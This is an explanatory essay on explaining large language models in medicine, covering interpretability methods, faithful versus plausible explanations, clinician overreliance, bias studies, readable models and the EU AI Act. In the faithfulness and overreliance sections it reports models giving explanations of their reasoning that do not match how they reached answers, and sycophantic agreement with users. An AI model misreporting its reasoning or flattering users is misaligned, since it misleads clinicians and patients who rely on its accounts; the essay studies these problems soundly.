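# Explaining large language models in medicine and science, and the risk of relying on them too much

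## How a language model reaches an answer, and what it would mean to explain it

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a neural network trained to predict text. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that a single model can summarize records, answer questions, handle documentation and support decisions, among other clinical tasks. The model develops its own methods for these tasks during training, as billions of internal numbers change to fit the data, instead of following methods that someone programmed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how models do most of the things they do.

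The gap matters when somebody is about to act on an answer. A doctor who receives a drug suggestion may want to know why the model made it, but people mean different things by "why".

### From question to answer

A language model might be asked, "A man who takes warfarin has a sore knee. Which common painkiller should he avoid?" "Ibuprofen" is a good answer, because warfarin slows blood clotting and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding.

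Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rarer word such as "warfarin" may become two or three tokens, depending on the model. Each token in the model's fixed vocabulary has a long list of numbers that was tuned during training. From here on, the network works only with these lists.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers, which move information between token positions, and layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each position. In the warfarin question, attention might carry information about "warfarin" and "painkiller" to the end of the text, where the answer starts, and later layers might combine the two. After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The first piece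 of "ibuprofen" might get 60% and "aspirin" 15%. The software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

Because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, the same question can get different answers on different days. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the explanations a model writes for its answers can also vary from run to run.

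A model works in sequence in two senses. It produces text one token at a time, and it computes each token through a series of layers whose intermediate steps don't appear in the text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model produced "Austin", and the researchers found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which showed that an unwritten intermediate step had shaped the answer.

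A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is visible and becomes part of the input for the next. A model can write that warfarin slows clotting and that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed before it names the drug, so those sentences are part of its input when it does. Researchers call such text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers now train some models to write long traces before they answer. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical models, cites OpenAI's o1 series as the example that set this direction. Writing a trace does not always improve the answer, though. The review reports that Med-R1, a model for medical images, gave more accurate final answers in versions trained to leave the trace out.

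An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. It might look up the man's medication list, order a clotting test, read the result and draft a message to his doctor. Baydili and colleagues observe that evaluating an agent means evaluating a chain of models, data sources, tools and human interventions, rather than one model with one output. If the agent misread the medication list at the start, an explanation of how it worded the message won't reveal the mistake.

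### Why a risk score is easier to explain

Doctors have long used scores that a person can work out on paper. Such a score might have ten yes-or-no items (over 65, high blood pressure, a previous stroke and so on), where each "yes" adds a point and four or more points mean treatment. Anyone can redo the sum and check whether age tipped the decision by removing its point and seeing if the total drops below four. Ten yes-or-no items allow only 1,024 combinations of answers, so someone could list every possible input and its output on a few sheets of paper.

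None of this applies to a language model. Anthropic says a model performs billions of operations for each word it writes, and the parts have no labels. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a single neuron typically does several apparently unrelated jobs, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A neuron's contribution therefore usually has no single meaning, unlike the point for age.

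A language model also has no fixed list of inputs. The ten-item score uses only its ten items, whereas a model takes in whatever the user types, including the order and the punctuation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which changes of spacing or capitalisation altered a model's output, and they note that even deleting a comma can do so. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a question of 100 tokens could in principle be any of 10^500 sequences. Most of those would be gibberish, but the rest would still be far too many to list.

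Language models also differ from older medical AI in their output. Baydili and colleagues describe the older systems as mostly using one model for one clinical objective, with the input and endpoint set in advance. A language model may answer the warfarin question with a paragraph that names the right drug, gives a doubtful dose for the alternative and adds a sensible warning about alcohol. Each of these parts needs its own explanation, because explaining one may not explain the others.

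### Four things that people call an explanation

The simplest kind is a model that a person can read, such as the points score or a short decision tree. Researchers call these models inherently interpretable because the calculation is its own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting that label without testing it. Some researchers had treated attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as a built-in explanation of a network's output, until others showed that attention patterns could mislead. The risk of mislabeling a model this way is slight for a ten-item sum and grows with the model's size.

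A post-hoc explanation comes after the decision, from a separate method or request. Saliency maps, a common form, shade the pixels of an X-ray, or the words of a question, that seem to have influenced the output most. SHAP, another form, quantifies each input's influence using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of bleeding as 10% with no information, 20% given only that he takes warfarin, 14% given only his age, and 30% given both. Adding warfarin first raises the estimate by 10 points (from 10 to 20), and adding it second raises it by 16 (from 14 to 30), so SHAP credits warfarin with the average, 13 points. Age adds 4 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, so it gets 7. Together, the two shares account for the 20-point rise from 10% to 30%.

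The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Ten inputs make 1,024 combinations, but a question of 100 tokens makes about 10^30, so in practice the software has to approximate. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that the amount of computation required limits the use of such methods on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Removing words also leaves unnatural text, and a model may respond to it in ways that have little to do with the original question. Even exact shares would show the doctor that "warfarin" mattered, but not what the model did with it.

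A model writes its reasoning trace before or along with the answer, so the trace can affect the answer. Sim and Chen's comparison of medical models counts the trace as "built-in interpretability" for several of them, including DeepSeek-R1. The same review describes clinicians who read DeepSeek-R1's traces on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and found cases where the reasoning supported one option but the model chose another. A user can also ask the model for its reasons after it answers. Those reasons are post-hoc, and Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that they involve real introspection, because the model generates them by the same process as the answer, with no separate information about how it reached that answer.

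Finally, researchers can try to read the network's internal computation directly, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Dallas sentence. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Of the four approaches, only this one studies the mechanism of a large network itself, and its results are still partial. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers also don't yet agree on terms. Sim and Chen classify SHAP and saliency maps as "mechanistic" evaluation, though these methods mostly measure how much each piece of the input contributes to the output.

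### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility, and an explanation can have one without the other. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and a plausible explanation is one that people find convincing.

A model can give a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 when it does not write out the steps. They found parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That account is highly plausible, because the method gives 95 and most readers would use it, but it does not describe what the network did. Anthropic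 suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them.

A false explanation of a correct sum does no harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They write that if the explanation is convincing but false, this may be the worst case of all. In medicine, a model might recommend against surgery and cite the patient's heart disease when its output actually depended on the name of the referring clinic. The surgeon would find the heart disease in the record and be satisfied with the explanation.

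An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing, which can be useful. If a model misread a potassium result, a faithful explanation will show the mistake, and a doctor will rightly consider it a bad reason for the model's answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also say that better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because the silly-looking explanations would warn them off wrong answers. Yet none of the highlights would show what drove the output. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful,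 and much of the later argument about medicine depends on which of these properties a person cares about.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think that nobody will find a perfectly faithful explanation, because any account shorter than the computation leaves something out. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or kinds of input, and ask how faithful it needs to be. But *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that commercial demand for user-friendly products pushes developers towards convincing explanations, possibly at the expense of faithful ones.

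### Following advice, right and wrong

Someone still has to decide whether to follow a model's advice, however good or bad the explanation is. Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling. A doctor may distrust a model and still follow its advice because she has only four minutes left for the patient.

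A worked example helps with the measures. A model answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. The clinician who uses it responds as follows.

| | Clinician follows the answer | Clinician rejects the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Model is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Her overreliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and her underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. If she corrects every wrong answer she rejects, and makes an error every time she rejects a right one, she gets 76 + 8 = 84 cases correct, compared with the model's 80. But if she corrects only four of the eight wrong answers she rejects, she gets 80 correct, the same as the model.

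The two rates have to be reported together. Suppose a training course makes her more suspicious, so that she follows only 6 of the 20 wrong answers but now rejects 14 of the 80 right ones. Overreliance has halved to 30%, but accuracy, on the original assumption, has dropped to 80 cases out of 100 (66 + 14). Whether patients are worse off depends on which errors harm them more. A hospital that recorded only how often its doctors accepted the model's suggestions (88% before the course, 72% after) could not tell that overreliance and accuracy had both fallen.

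Some of the 12 wrong answers that the clinician "followed" may be ones she would have given by herself, which the simple rates don't show. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, discusses measures that account for this by having people write down their own answer before they see the advice. Suppose our clinician did so and was right at first in 13 of the 20 cases where the model was wrong. She kept her answer in 8 of them and gave it up in 5. Her relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that she kept despite wrong advice, is 8 out of 13, or about 62%. Of her 12 wrong final answers, 5 had been right before she saw the advice and 7 had already been wrong.

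The same calculation works for good advice. Say she was wrong at first in 20 of the 80 cases where the model was right, and switched to the model's answer in 16 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Without the model, she would have had 60 + 13 = 73 cases right. With it, she corrected 16 answers but gave up five correct ones, which brought her total to 84, a net gain of 11.

Twenty of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected a first answer in this way. Twenty also used novices, which limits how far their results apply to clinicians. A further difficulty with language models is that their output can be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, and a table of right and wrong answers can't capture this. For example, a doctor who accepts a discharge plan with nine sound items and one dangerous item was right to rely on the model for the nine but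 wrong to rely on it for the other.

Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. The standard definition, from Mosier and colleagues and quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes a tendency to let automated cues replace careful searching and thinking. This leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because no prompt came. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) measured both using software that warned of prescribing mistakes, years before language models reached clinics. Correct warnings reduced errors by 58.8%, while false or missing warnings increased them by 86.6%.

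The way models write can also encourage overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues point to fluent, confident prose and to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A doctor who suspects gout and receives three polished paragraphs supporting that diagnosis has little reason to consider others. Researchers have studied underreliance less, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm, and cites people who hesitated to accept predictions from models that were substantially more accurate than humans.

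### Three views of what to do

Nobody can fully explain how large language models reach their answers, and people disagree about what to require before using those answers in serious decisions. Some would require an explanation, and many of them would prefer a model simple enough to read. Others would rely on validation, which means testing a system on cases its developers did not use to build it, to measure how often it is right or whether it helps patients. They consider an explanation of how the system works optional.

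A third group wants answers that users can check. Whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin doesn't depend on what happened inside the network, and a user can look it up in a drug reference. Herrewijnen and colleagues lean toward this view when they propose treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh. The model would set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, and the doctor would decide. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is somewhat at odds with the proposal.

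Much of the disagreement is about facts. Demanding explanations makes more sense if a model's written reasons usually match what drove its answer, or if researchers can audit its internals and the long run of decisions that an agent makes. It makes less sense if explanations do not help clinicians catch errors. Checkable answers protect patients only if people check them, so it matters how often doctors and patients follow wrong advice and what makes them do so less often. Science also raises the question of whether researchers need to understand an instrument before they can believe what they find with it.

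## The case for requiring explanations

People who would require explanations usually accept that AI can be accurate. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, grant that AI systems have made fewer errors than traditional methods, but still conclude that leaving out explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine. A doctor who knows only that a system's error rate is low can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient, and she has little to say when the patient asks how it reached its conclusion.

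### Finding errors before they cause harm

In the mid-1990s a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project held back its best models. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

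Another model in the project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have discharged people who badly needed that treatment.

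Ordinary testing would not have exposed the mistake. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk would have looked accurate. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find and change the weight it gave to asthma.

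Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible readable model and data on 14,199 patients. It has the form

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

where each f is a graph that a doctor can look at. There are 46 graphs for single features and 10 for pairs. The age graph runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those of 85 and over, a difference of 0.60. On the log-odds scale that such models normally use, this multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and so did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. A developer can flatten or redraw any of these graphs and leave the others alone. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 and 0.849 of two methods that nobody can easily read.

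Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on that care. No accuracy score computed from the data can show that the model suits one use and not the other, which is the strongest argument for reading the model.

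Amann and colleagues describe another case, a model at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that seemed to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays. It had actually learned to recognize the X-ray machine the hospital used for intensive-care patients. They argue that an explanation method would have shown the developers this before clinical testing began. Testing did reveal this problem, because the model's performance collapsed at other hospitals. But testing elsewhere might not have revealed the asthma problem, because other hospitals also treat asthma patients aggressively.

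Finding a false rule in a readable model still depends on what the reader knows. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted common medical knowledge, but a false rule that sounded sensible might have gone unnoticed.

### Detecting unfair treatment

A model may also give worse advice to some groups of people. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were also more likely to send patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+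 for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups got mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as other patients.

A gay man who goes to the emergency room with stomach pain and gets a psychiatric referral from a model can't see what it would have recommended for somebody else. If the model came with a faithful explanation, his doctor could see that his sexuality had affected the result and ignore the referral. Amann and colleagues therefore treat explanation as a requirement of justice. The scale of use makes this more pressing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) points out that a biased model could carry its bias into every encounter, without the variability that lets people notice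 bias in a single clinician.

However, Omar and colleagues didn't need explanations to find these differences. They changed the patient's background and compared the answers, which anyone with access to a model can do. Their results show that somebody has to look for bias, but not that explanations are the best way to find it.

Later results are also mixed. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in that test showed a difference after correction for the number of comparisons. An earlier part of the work, with four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so it may have missed smaller biases. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on the configuration, the same reference patient received the high opioid dose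 in 6% to 93% of responses. Young and Matthews did not test income, housing or sexuality, so their results do not contradict what Omar and colleagues found about those characteristics.

Random variation makes such results harder to interpret. When Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added demographic descriptions to 150 medical exam questions in *Beyond Accuracy*, 20.3% of the answers changed, according to Young and Matthews. But Young and Matthews also cite work on six models in which 2.5% to 23.7% of decisions changed when researchers reran the same prompt. Some of the 20.3% may therefore be noise, and a doctor who tried one patient's case twice with different details could easily mistake noise for bias.

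A bad explanation can lead to a false accusation of bias. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that imitated the scores. This model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so ProPublica's model could match the scores without working the way COMPAS did.

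### Consent and the duty to give reasons

A patient who agrees to an operation has to understand what she is agreeing to. Amann and colleagues apply this to AI by comparing it with an MRI scan. A patient doesn't need to know every detail of how the scanner works, but she should know the basic principles and the risks. They think a doctor should at least be able to say what an AI system takes in, what it produces, and how it learned from examples.

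A hospital leaflet about a language model could meet that fairly low standard. Amann and colleagues' ethical argument requires more. Suppose a system recommends another round of chemotherapy because its developers trained it to maximize survival. A patient who cares more about having less pain in her last months needs to know that the recommendation is based on a goal she doesn't share. Amann and colleagues argue that she can find this out only if she and her doctor can see which factors affect the system's recommendations.

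Doctors need reasons as well. Amann and colleagues distinguish between explaining how a system works in general and explaining one result. Doctors know the chemistry behind a blood test but usually can't explain why an individual result came out as it did. They accept this, and Amann and colleagues agree that general explanations may be enough for some uses of AI. For riskier uses, they want individual predictions explained so that a doctor who disagrees with the system has something to check. If a model recommends stopping a blood pressure drug because of a low reading, she can see that the reading is from last year, when the patient had a stomach bug. Without a reason, she has to choose between her own judgment and a system that may have a better record. Amann and colleagues worry that doctors would then practice "defensive medicine" and follow the system to avoid blame.

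Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. The two sides disagree about what a patient must understand to give consent: how the system reached its advice, or the possible benefits and harms of following it. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI with idiopathic conditions. Patients routinely consent to treatment for these, as long as someone tells them that the cause is unknown.

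They also object that many arguments for explanation treat using an opaque tool as letting the tool decide. A doctor who gets an unexplained suggestion from a language model can look into it, come to agree with it and give the patient her own reasons. The consent argument is weaker in that case, but not when the doctor can't justify the advice herself and passes it on because the system is usually right.

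### Deciding who is responsible

Suppose a model recommends a dose, the doctor prescribes it and the patient's kidneys fail. A nurse may have mistyped the patient's weight, the developer may have trained the model on too few patients with kidney disease, or the doctor may have ignored a warning. A different person would be responsible in each case, and a patient who can't find out what happened may be unable to hold anyone to account. Amann and colleagues cite legal scholars who think that contract and negligence law will probably require explanations, although the courts had not settled the question in 2020.

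Rudin uses COMPAS to show how easily errors go unnoticed in a complicated system. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. If people make a typing error in 1% of them, the chance that a form has at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant who can't see the calculation can't tell whether an error kept him in jail. Rudin also thinks secrecy gives companies the wrong incentives, because they profit from the predictions and don't suffer when one is wrong.

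Good records would solve part of this problem without explaining anything. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, define accountability as being able to trace every decision to a specific version of a model. If the hospital also kept the input, an investigator could correct the mistyped weight, run that version again several times and see whether the error had affected the dose. Showing that a gap in the training data was to blame would be much harder, because the same test would require retraining the model, which nobody can do for every complaint.

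### Rudin's case for readable models

Under all four arguments, any explanation would do if it were good enough. Rudin doesn't think a separate explanation of a black box can be good enough for high-stakes decisions. A perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. Rudin concludes that people can't trust the original model either, but this doesn't follow, because a hospital might have good evidence from testing that a model works even if every explanation of it is poor.

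Her alternative is to use models that people can read from the start. She calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and test results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved accuracy more than switching algorithms did.

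She also reports that a model with three rules predicted arrests in Florida about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. No expert wrote these rules. An algorithm searched for the list that minimized

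share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it removes errors in at least 1% of cases. Searching through every possible list would take impossibly long, but mathematical shortcuts let the algorithm find the best one in under a minute.

Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task, so they would at least have to try building one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that black-box models are ever needed for high-stakes decisions.

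Unlike Rudin, Amann and colleagues think neural networks are more accurate than traditional readable methods at many tasks. They also think approximate explanations have some value. The pneumonia project's results partly support each side. In one dataset, the neural network beat logistic regression by 0.09, a large gap. In the other, it led by about 0.02, and the newer readable model closed most of that gap.

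Rudin's argument is harder to apply to language models, because most of their work does not start from a table. A points score can't read a ten-page referral letter, work out what the referring doctor is worried about and draft a reply. Rudin says that even image recognition models can be made partly readable without losing accuracy, but a model that writes open-ended clinical text is much more complex than one made of three rules or 56 graphs. Her proposed mandate would not forbid such a model, since it applies only where a readable model does the job equally well.

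The requirement could still forbid some uses of language models, such as asking a chatbot to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death from test results when a readable model can calculate it. A hospital could instead use the language model to extract the 46 features from the notes, then calculate the risk with the readable model. The doctor could check each feature against the record. The extraction would remain opaque, but its mistakes would be easier to find than mistakes in a finished risk estimate.

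### What European law asks for

As Barbosa and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who use a high-risk system can interpret its output, understand its limits and oversee it. The Act doesn't adopt Rudin's position, and it doesn't require any particular explanation method. Three of its articles matter most here, and their requirements differ.

Article 13 is about transparency towards deployers, the organizations that use a system, such as hospitals. The developer must give them instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, along with information for interpreting its output. A general account of how the system behaves can satisfy much of this. The article mentions features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a saliency map or a SHAP score would help a developer comply, but the law doesn't require either.

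Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it, and they must stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. An explanation helps meet this requirement if it helps them do these things. An answer with a source that the doctor can check might serve just as well. A persuasive explanation that made her less likely to override a mistake would work against the article's purpose.

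Article 86 lets people ask a hospital for a clear and meaningful explanation if the hospital relied on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them, and they think the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. The hospital must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which it can do without knowing what happened inside the network. The article also doesn't require the explanation to be faithful to the model. Rudin made the same complaint about the EU's earlier data protection law, which left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete.

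Under the text of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Most software that helps with diagnosis or treatment meets this condition. Barbosa and colleagues write that the Act covers every medical device, which is broader than the adopted text. A general chatbot whose developer doesn't market it for medical use is not normally a medical device, even if doctors ask it about patients every day.

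Article 86 is even narrower because it applies only to a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage but not diagnosis in general. A patient could therefore demand an explanation under Article 86 if an AI system put them at the back of the emergency queue, but generally not if an AI scan reader missed their tumor.

Most of this has not taken effect yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

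### Doctors can't fully explain themselves either

People who think tested performance is enough ask why a machine should have to meet a standard that doctors don't. An experienced doctor may sense that a child is seriously ill before being able to say why. Amann and colleagues concede that medicine often relies on experience that nobody can fully explain. But they argue that this doesn't justify going without an explanation when one is available, and that even a partial account of the main factors a model uses is better than none.

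Blackman and Veerapen quote a paper that gives another reply, using the example of lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. Doctors don't fully know how lithium works, but they know what they considered before prescribing it. A doctor might decide against it because the clinical trials included hardly anyone of her patient's age. If she used an opaque model, she wouldn't know whether age had affected its recommendation.

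This reply wrongly assumes that doctors always know their own reasons. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of the White medical students and residents believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. If asked to explain a rating, they would probably have talked about the patient's symptoms.

A better reply is that other people can hold a doctor accountable for her reasons. A colleague or a court can question her and compare her answers with the patient's record and her other decisions, and she can lose her license if she lied. Her colleagues also have different blind spots, so a second opinion may catch her mistake, whereas asking the same model again may just produce the same one. A language model will also answer questions about its reasons, so this reply depends on whether its answers are worth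 less than a doctor's.

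## The case for testing instead of explaining

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium steadies a patient's mood. Doctors still had good reason to use both drugs, because patients got better. People who favor testing think a hospital may likewise use an AI model for a particular job if good studies show that it does that job well, even if nobody can explain its answers.

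### Results before theories

Explanations have misled doctors before. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that this was wrong. In another trial, researchers tried to prevent cancer by giving high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people who took the supplements got cancer and died at higher rates than those who didn't.

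An explanation of a model can mislead because it describes correlations that may not be causes. A doctor might learn from an explanation that a model predicts more hospital readmissions for patients with a negative cocaine test. That correlation may help predict readmissions, but it doesn't show her how to prevent them.

Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths if the readable model is less accurate. Suppose a readable model finds 850 of 1,000 cancers and an opaque one finds 900. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses 50 more cancers, so it needs to show that patients get something in return. This argument doesn't apply where Rudin is right that readable models are just as accurate.

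The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk had never been tested for deciding whom to send home. Defenders of testing are right that a trial of that use would have exposed the problem, but asthma patients might have been sent home and died during the trial. Reading the model's rule exposed the problem without putting anyone at risk. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial starts. They also reject the choice between testing and explaining, since a hospital can demand both.

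### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a philosophical basis for relying on tests. Under their account, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, the staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

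Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable. Developers can compare its output with known solutions and with experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects something real or is a side effect of how they built the model. They can also look at how well earlier systems worked in practice and ask experts to judge the output.

Durán and Jongsma also think that explaining an opaque model with a second program leaves the doctor with the same problem. If the second program produces a heat map of which inputs most affected the model's output, she needs a reason to believe the heat map, and she usually can't inspect that program either. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a points score, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent about transparency. They say that reliabilism does not require it, but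 later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

A harder problem is that a system's reliability depends on the group of cases. Dose-AI might be right for 98% of patients but only 70% of those with failing kidneys, so a doctor treating one of them can't rely on the 98% figure. Testers can report results for kidney patients separately. But the doctor's patient may also be 85 and taking an unusual drug, and the more closely a group matches him, the fewer test cases it contains.

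Even when doctors are justified in believing an algorithm, they still have to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. For the same reason, Durán and Jongsma want treatment systems to rank several options and list their risks. They think that getting only one option, rather than the algorithm's opacity, harms a patient who would give up some survival time for less pain. Offering ranked options addresses much of Amann and colleagues' worry about consent, provided somebody tells the patient what the ranking is based on.

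### One patient at a time

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize explanation methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. As Cinà and colleagues summarize the argument, these methods can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but not decide whether to trust its output for a particular patient. For example, a heat map might highlight a kidney on a scan, but the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same patch of pixels, so she falls back on intuition.

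Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In a health record, a doctor can assess an explanation that singles out blood sugar and body mass index. Language models fall somewhere between the two. If "potassium" is highlighted, the doctor understands the word, but the highlighting doesn't show whether the model treated the value as high or low.

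McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, conclude that explanations of this kind are not sufficient for good clinical decisions and may not be necessary. They also use the comparison with drugs, where a doctor needs to know that a drug works, in which patients and with what side effects, but not how it works. They describe two cases in which a doctor can reach a defensible decision without an explanation from the model.

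In the first case, a tool predicts whether patients are ready to leave the hospital or likely to be back within 48 hours. It gives the same prediction for two patients. One has good insurance and lives in the city, so he can easily return if the tool is wrong. The other lives in a rural area, has poor insurance and tends not to seek care when he needs it. A mistake would be much more dangerous for him, so a careful doctor might keep him longer. She couldn't have learned this from an explanation of the prediction, because the patients differ in what would happen after a mistake.

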